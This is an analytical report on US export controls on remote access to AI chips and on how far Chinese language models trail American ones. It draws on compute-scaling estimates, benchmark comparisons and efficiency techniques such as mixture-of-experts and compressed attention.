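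Some Chinese customers carry their data to chips abroad instead of sending it over the internet. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home.

The figure given earlier for China's share of the world's compute excludes these rented chips, but they matter a great deal to some developers. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the compute it trains on and prioritizes overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

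### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule restricts rental by controlling the chips in the data centre. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will serve certain customers on a large scale. Those customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran, so they include a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary.

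The licence requirement also covers chips that an operator already has. A data centre that bought chips to serve European customers may need a licence to switch them to Chinese customers later.

The threshold is 12 million TPP for a data centre. An H100's TPP is 989 trillion operations per second times 16 bits, so:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

Another law firm, Perkins Coie, used almost the same conversion for an earlier rule, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B300's TPP is highest for 4-bit numbers, at about 54,000, so 222 of them reach the threshold, or about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

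Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't get around the limit by dividing a large cluster among several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, which could work for inference but would be nearly useless for training a large model. At 40% utilisation, the main training phase of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take just over a year on 760 H100s, compared with 28 days on 10,000. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary.

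Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Without one, they must cut back or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". That threat will matter most to operators who want to keep buying new American chips.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Microsoft, for example, could still equip its own data centre in Malaysia. Stan (2026) adds in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the US may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions.

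One gap in the rule is its exemption for recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The chips that run these systems can often train language models too, so inspectors would need to know what a customer is computing. Data centres inside the United States may be another gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build them there and use them from abroad. A control on exports and foreign transfers does not obviously apply to chips that never leave the country, and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the new controls as covering certain foreign data-centre activities.

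### Early effects

Suppliers went further than the rule required. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report in Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The halt may last only until the companies work out how to comply. Nanos and colleagues report that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

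SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This gives a rough idea of how much American hardware Chinese companies were planning to rent. In late November a B300 cost $7.19 an hour, or about $63,000 a year, so $12.58 billion would rent 200,000 of them for one year or about 67,000 for three. At roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents per B300, the three-year figure is about 150,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate would be higher if long contracts were cheaper than the market price, and lower if some of the business was not with Chinese customers. It also leaves out rentals that have continued.

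The B300's rental price had fallen by only 7% since the end of October, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Existing customers still have until February, so the price may fall further. But demand for compute is strong elsewhere, and data centres in Asia are already approaching American companies to replace their Chinese clients. Any chips that move from Chinese to American clients would widen the American lead in compute that developers can use.

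Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times citing people familiar with the matter. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't have caused much of that delay, which one source blamed partly on American safeguards against distillation. The same source thought the compute restrictions could push the release into 2027. Both forecasts come from anonymous sources, and companies that oppose the controls may have reason to exaggerate the harm or play it down.

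### Bills before Congress

The House of Representatives has passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. Lawler argued that existing controls on physical exports do not apply when Chinese companies use chips through the cloud. The November rule partly addresses this by controlling the hardware, but Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable. A law would give BIS firmer authority, and a later administration could not repeal it without Congress.

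ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes several Senate proposals. One would let Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China, which could make a decision like the H200 one harder to carry out. Another would have the Commerce Department track chips to check that they stay where the buyer said they would. This could have helped in the Megaspeed case, in which Bloomberg reporters compared the company's imports with the number of chips Nvidia found at its sites. A third would press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on equipment for Chinese chipmakers. It could affect China's own chip production more than its access to American chips, because SMIC depends on Dutch lithography machines.

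Enforcement has also depended on relations with China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026, the Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, even though BIS normally writes export controls.

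### Would selling more chips keep China dependent?

Huang argues that the United States should sell chips to China so that Chinese developers keep using CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. Without American chips, they would have to write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei would get their money and bug reports. American companies would also give up the world's second-largest market. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi objects that Huang is inconsistent in claiming that the sales would not change how much compute China has but would decide whether China stays on CUDA.

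Those two claims could both be true if China could make all the chips it wanted, because American chips would then replace Chinese ones and the total would stay about the same. But the memory shortage limits Huawei to far fewer chips than its customers would buy, so for now most American chips would add to China's total. A million H200s would provide a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's output for 2026.

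Chinese buyers have turned to domestic chips. Until 2024 they trained nearly all their language models on Western hardware, but the DeepSeek and Meituan projects described earlier rely on Chinese chips. Supporters of sales see this as the self-reliance they warned about. Customers that once avoided Huawei are paying for its next chips and finding the faults in its software, and Huawei would keep some of that progress even if Nvidia returned to the market.

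Supporters of the controls see the same purchases as a sign of how short of compute Chinese companies are. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them, and the smuggling suggests that they do. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Huawei cannot meet existing demand, and it raised its prices in September 2026. Because Huawei sells everything it can make, it would not lose many orders to Nvidia, though the competition would probably force it to charge less and leave it less to invest.

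The Chinese government has also made it harder for Chinese companies to keep depending on American chips. When the United States reopened H20 sales in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. China may therefore block purchases that the United States allows, or accept only as many chips as it needs until its own industry can replace them. Supporters of sales can reply that the sudden American ban on H20 sales in April 2025 had shown China the risk of relying on American suppliers.

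On the evidence so far, withholding chips preserves more of the American hardware lead than selling them, at least for the next two years or so. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to support only about a million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2028, so large American sales before then could easily double the computing power available to China each year. The case for selling would be stronger if CXMT solved the memory shortage and Huawei had chips left over, because each Nvidia sale would then be more likely to take a customer from Huawei.

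## How far does having less compute put Chinese models behind?

Since late 2025, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months on the broadest tests. That lag is short given that China has about a seventh as much compute. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, and American developers multiply their compute every year, so even a large gap in compute puts China only a fairly short time behind. The lag shrank in the first half of 2026 but has probably grown again since October.

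### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

A language model's error measures how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper explains the formula for training compute, found that this error falls as a power of the compute (C) that the developer uses, provided the developer divides it sensibly between a larger model and more text:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11% whatever the starting point. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP cuts the error by the same percentage as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes ten times as much additional compute.

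To turn this into a delay, we need to know how fast the leaders are moving. Suppose that the effective compute behind the best American model grows by a factor of g each year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a method that halves the calculation needed counts the same as twice as many chips. If the American model has k times the effective compute of the best Chinese one, American developers were at the Chinese level T years ago, where g^T = k. Taking logarithms and converting to months gives:

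lag = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year (g = 12). With a tenfold compute gap (k = 10), the lag is 12 months × ln 10 ÷ ln 12, or about 11 months.

The largest known training runs have been growing a little more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ in September 2026. That is a 45-fold increase in three and a half years, or about threefold a year. If efficiency still triples each year, g is 9 and the lag is nearly 13 months.

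But efficiency has probably been improving faster recently. The best models without reasoning training gained six points a year on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI finds that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. If efficiency now improves tenfold a year, which is only a guess, g is 30 and the lag falls to about eight months.

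| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Lag if k = 4 | Lag if k = 10 | Lag if k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.6 months | 12.6 months | 15.1 months |
| 12 | 6.7 months | 11.1 months | 13.4 months |
| 30 | 4.9 months | 8.1 months | 9.8 months |

The lag stays constant as long as k and g do. If both countries' compute grows by the same percentage each year, American developers can add far more chips than Chinese developers without pulling further ahead in months. The lag also changes little when k does. At g = 12, doubling the American advantage adds only about three months.

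### Why k is not the ratio of national stocks

k compares the effective compute behind two particular models, each of which uses only a small part of its country's stock, so it can differ from the seven-to-one ratio in national stocks. Using that ratio as k would give a lag of about nine months at g = 12. A Chinese developer that put an unusually large share of its chips into one run could get much closer to the leading American model than that, while one that had to share chips with many domestic rivals could end up further behind.

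The training runs are a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released three months later. The ratio is about 16, although Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At g = 12, that implies a lag of 13 months, but Kimi K2 Thinking was only about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index.

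If g was 12, a seven-month lag corresponds to a k of about 4, meaning Moonshot got about four times as much out of each operation as OpenAI did. Better algorithms could explain some of this, and so could distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. Alternatively, g may have been higher than 12. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Physical compute is a poor predictor of an individual model's score. Epoch AI's (also speculative) estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 120 times the figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet the two scored within a point of each other. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, used about the same training compute as its R1, from January 2025, but scored nearly seven points higher, a pace of about eight points a year. A developer that kept up this pace while the leaders gained 14 points a year would fall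 about five months further behind each year.

### Epoch AI's comparisons

These scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability by finding the values that best fit all the benchmark results. AI models can therefore be compared on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

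Every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Newer scores run to August 2026. A Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two successive American leaders, so its lag lies between the times since their releases. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, uses this method for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Applying it to other leading Chinese models gives:

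| Chinese model | Release | ECI | American leaders just below and above | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
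| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and American models passed those levels between December 2025 and April 2026, so its true lag could be three to seven months. Given that uncertainty, a one-month difference between rows means little. The fall in the lag from about seven months to about five is more believable because several models contribute to it, but it only reverses a rise during 2025.

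Most of the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. These two figures are consistent because the leading American score rose much faster than usual between October 2025 and April 2026, by more than 11 points in six and a half months. At that speed, eight points take between four and five months, compared with seven months at the long-run pace of 14 points a year.

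### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag, of about eight months, when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). It ran nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, and it controlled which tools and how many tokens the models could use.

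CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800, each give or take 28 points. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times higher, so it should solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves half the time.

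The size of the gap varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 79% | – | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 74% |
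| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 90% | 97% |

DeepSeek's published results look much better. CAISI notes that they put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek's technical report makes a more modest claim, that the model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

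### Public and held-out benchmarks

One possible reason for the difference is that DeepSeek's model had been trained on the public questions or very similar ones. CAISI's suite included two held-out benchmarks to guard against this. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are semi-private, so a few outside organisations may have seen them.

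DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low scores on both held-out benchmarks are weaker evidence of contamination than they appear. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as DeepSeek's model on both software benchmarks, with 73% on the public one and 41% on the held-out one, PortBench. Unless OpenAI's model had also seen the public questions, the likelier explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from middling ones. On the public mathematics tests, every leading model scores above 90%, which leaves almost no room for a gap between them to show.

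The ECI supports this reading. It relies heavily on public benchmarks but adjusts for their difficulty, and it places DeepSeek-V4-Pro just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI used a different method and also found the model comparable to GPT-5.

The ECI also suggests that CAISI's choice of model lengthened the lag it measured. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored nearly two points higher on the ECI, which puts its lag at five to six and a half months. The result also depends on CAISI's decision to weight the five fields equally. If its ability scores rest on these nine benchmarks alone, the three on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst make up half of the total. A company choosing a model for science or mathematics would see a much smaller difference.

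CAISI had found a similar pattern with Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93% to 92%, but scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

### Why a gap of "2.7%" says little

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the American lead at only 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess, and the best American model was 39 points ahead. The Elo formula converts this into the share of comparisons that the better model should win:

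P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

The 2.7% figure is the 39-point gap divided by a total score of about 1,450. But an Elo scale has no natural zero, so the total means nothing by itself. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the figure to 1.6% without changing the outcome of any comparison.

Winning 56% of votes is a small lead, but votes measure which answers people like. Many questions are easy enough that an older model answers them well, and voters may be unable to tell which of two answers to a hard question is right. The percentage also can't be converted into months. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was only 2.4% below the best American model on the ECI, yet it had not quite reached the level of GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

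China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage gap like this is hard to interpret unless the underlying scale has a meaningful zero. In July, Kimi K3 was also about 3% below the American leader on the ECI, and it lagged by four to five months.

### Kimi K3's uneven results

Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. By some results, it matched the leading American models. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. Both American models were less than six weeks old. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or the use of software tools, and none tested hacking or work with very long documents. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored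 below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

The estimated lag depends almost as much on the choice of index as on the choice of benchmark. scaling01 calculates a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Artificial Analysis set the Intelligence Index's weights by hand, with more than half on software agents and short coding problems. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI is the better guide to the general lag because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is.

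Hacking produced the largest gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests by the British and American government institutes. In one, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models were able to run any code they chose in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

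The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare underlying ability. They call the results preliminary, partly because Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on the Chrome benchmark.

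If the leading models have recently improved sharply, a model can score far below them while being only a few months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute warned that two American models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, and that open models might not match those jumps as quickly.

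Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it performed about as well on three new simulated networks as the American model, which came out in June. Moonshot was therefore about four months behind, or five if we count up to November, when it published the model's parameters. The institute concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

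### The last three months of 2026

Comparisons of Chinese and American models can go out of date quickly. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the model a score of 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), by the Chinese commentator 佘, reports that the model would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to three. By 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If Artificial Analysis did not change the scale in between, newer American models had restored nearly the whole gap in six weeks.

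Moonshot also made this advance without training a new model from scratch. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with further training. Further training can raise scores quickly, but the gains may get harder to repeat on the same base model.

The scores also don't measure how much compute each answer takes. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model generated 150 million tokens on the index, against a median of 87 million for similar models. A developer short of chips can serve fewer customers with a model that needs more tokens per task, even if its answers are just as good.

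### Released and internal models

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but developers have stronger models that they haven't released yet. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced the model for limited use on 7 April, and didn't release Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public until 9 June. A comparison of public models therefore missed up to three and a half months of Anthropic's progress.

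This affects the lag less than one might expect. The lag is the time since American developers reached the current Chinese level, and OpenAI had passed Kimi K3's level with a public model by 5 March. Counting Mythos Preview from its first internal use would make that date only nine days earlier. Other American models presumably had internal versions too, and counting those would lengthen the lag further. But Chinese developers also finish models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two countries' release delays affects the lag. scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the United States adds about a month.

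Internal models matter more when estimating how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American level, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. In July, trend lines suggested that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview on the ECI in March 2027, 11 months after the American model was announced. This gap was longer than the four to five months since American models had been at Kimi K3's level, because the leading American models had since improved greatly. The British hacking results from December suggest that Moonshot may have caught up sooner at hacking, but they cover a narrow set of tasks.

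### Is the lag growing?

Published estimates leave it unclear how far Chinese models trail American ones. CFR's article on DeepSeek V4 suggested that the gap might be widening. According to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a CNAS report put the gap at three to 12 months and said China was catching up rapidly. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month gap.

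Some of this disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. The lag is shortest on the day a Chinese model is released, then grows by a month every month until the next Chinese advance. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on 16 July. If it was still the best Chinese model on 22 October, the day before its successor appeared, the lag had grown to about eight months.

Tests that use the same method over time suggest that Chinese models' lag shrank between late 2025 and mid-2026. On the ECI, the lag at release fell from about seven months to about five, and the British institute found a similar fall for hacking. The newest American models have probably lengthened the lag again, though the only evidence so far is an index that favours short software tasks. None of these measurements shows a lasting increase, even though the American lead in chips has been growing.

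Slower Chinese releases could lengthen the lag. Moonshot reportedly expects that losing overseas compute would double its release cycle to a year. If it did, and Moonshot's models were still five months behind on release day, the lag just before each new release would rise from 11 months to 17, and the average over a cycle from eight to 11. Other Chinese developers would shorten these lags by releasing strong models in between, as Alibaba did in May 2026, but many of them face the same restrictions on renting American chips.

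## Can efficient models and distillation make up for fewer chips?

Efficient methods and distillation let Chinese developers use a fraction of the compute to match an American model some months after its release. These methods don't cancel the American advantage in chips, because American developers can use nearly all of them too and have more compute. Chinese developers catch up most when they learn something that American companies have already paid to discover. In 2026, American companies tried to make it harder to learn from them in this way.

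### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense language model uses all of its parameters on every token. Most of them are in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model divides these layers into many parts, called experts, and adds a small network, the router, which scores the experts for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the model combines their outputs.

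In Moonshot's Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, or 3.7%. Training on a token therefore takes about as much compute as it would in a dense model with 104 billion parameters, though the full model can store far more knowledge.

This design reduces computation but not memory use. The next token may need any of the experts, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to stay in memory. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of ten Ascend 950DTs in the 144-gigabyte version, and users' conversations take up memory too. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on systems of at least 64 linked chips. Huawei's most severe shortage is of memory, so Chinese developers also need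 methods that save it.

### Compressed and sparse attention

To write each token, a model computes how relevant every earlier token is, a step called attention. It stores numbers for each earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. With a million earlier tokens, an ordinary model makes a million comparisons in every layer for each new token, and the cache takes up memory that could serve other users.

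*DeepSeek-V4* describes two ways of shortening this work, used in alternating layers. In Compressed Sparse Attention, the model merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, picks the most relevant merged entries with a quick scoring step, and applies full attention only to those. It also keeps a small window of recent tokens uncompressed. Heavily Compressed Attention merges far more tokens into each entry, but compares the new token with all the entries. At a context length of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. The same amount of cache memory could therefore hold ten times as many conversations of that length.

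Moonshot solved the same problem differently. In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, the model keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates with each token, so only the other 24 layers have a cache that grows with the text. DeepSeek has since gone further with a model whose layers share cache entries, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Most tokens in a prompt also skip much of the network, so the model activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing.

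These savings are largest for long documents and for agents that work for hours. On a short question, attention is a small part of the computation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs more arithmetic per token than V3.2 because it has more active parameters.

### Low-precision numbers

Developers can also store each number in fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so each small block of numbers shares a scaling factor that keeps them in a useful range. Rounding still introduces errors. To limit their effect, developers round the numbers during part of training so that the model's parameters adjust to the rounding.

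DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both store their experts' parameters in 4 bits. For now, this mainly saves memory. According to DeepSeek, current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

### What DeepSeek V3's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to efficient training with V3, which it released in December 2024. According to V3's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

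The figure is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This compute, spread over the reported hours, works out to about a third of the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which a skilled team can achieve. A few months earlier, Meta had trained Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on a similar amount of text. Training Llama took more than 11 times as much compute, almost entirely because every parameter was active for every token.

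But the $5.6 million covered only one successful training run. DeepSeek's report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips and building a data centre for them. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run accounted for between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its R&D compute for V3 cost between about $24 million and $56 million. The $5.6 million also excluded the additional training for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, but DeepSeek later put that cost at only $294,000.

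DeepSeek and Moonshot have since used their efficiency gains to train bigger models. The main training phase of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3's, and would have cost about $16 million at V3's rental price and chip utilisation. Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3's design and training methods make it 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. By that estimate, Moonshot could have trained a model as good as K2 on 40% of the compute. Instead, it raised the number of active parameters from 32.6 billion to 104.2 billion, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report. If both models had trained on the same number of tokens, K3 would have used 3.2 times as much physical compute and, with the efficiency gain, eight times as much effective compute.

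It is unclear whether the best Chinese models are more efficient than their American counterparts. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices also depend on profit margins, so they are an imperfect guide to compute. scaling01 thinks that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, around half as many as Kimi K3, and that American models generally need less reasoning to reach an answer. American companies don't publish their models' sizes, so the size comparison is based on a remark by a business partner.

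### How fast does efficiency improve?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold a year to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. In the best-known study, Ho and colleagues (2024) used data on several hundred language models to estimate progress in pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5-fold by a different method. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates gains in running models instead of training them. It divides the fall in the price of open-weight models by the fall in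 hardware prices, and attributes the rest, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found slower progress in a controlled experiment. Researchers trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, better data gave a 12-fold gain over the period and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Using the newest of both gave a 1.57-fold gain a year. The experiment left out data written by stronger models and the later training in which models learn to reason.

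Those omissions matter a lot for recent models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes later training and puts the gain at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match an existing model. Its weighted average is about 60-fold a year, and its median is 16-fold.

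The last column of this table shows how long it would take, at each rate, before a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute could reproduce the leader's current model without new chips. A seventh is about the ratio between the two countries' stocks. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the time in months is 12 × ln(7) ÷ ln(a).

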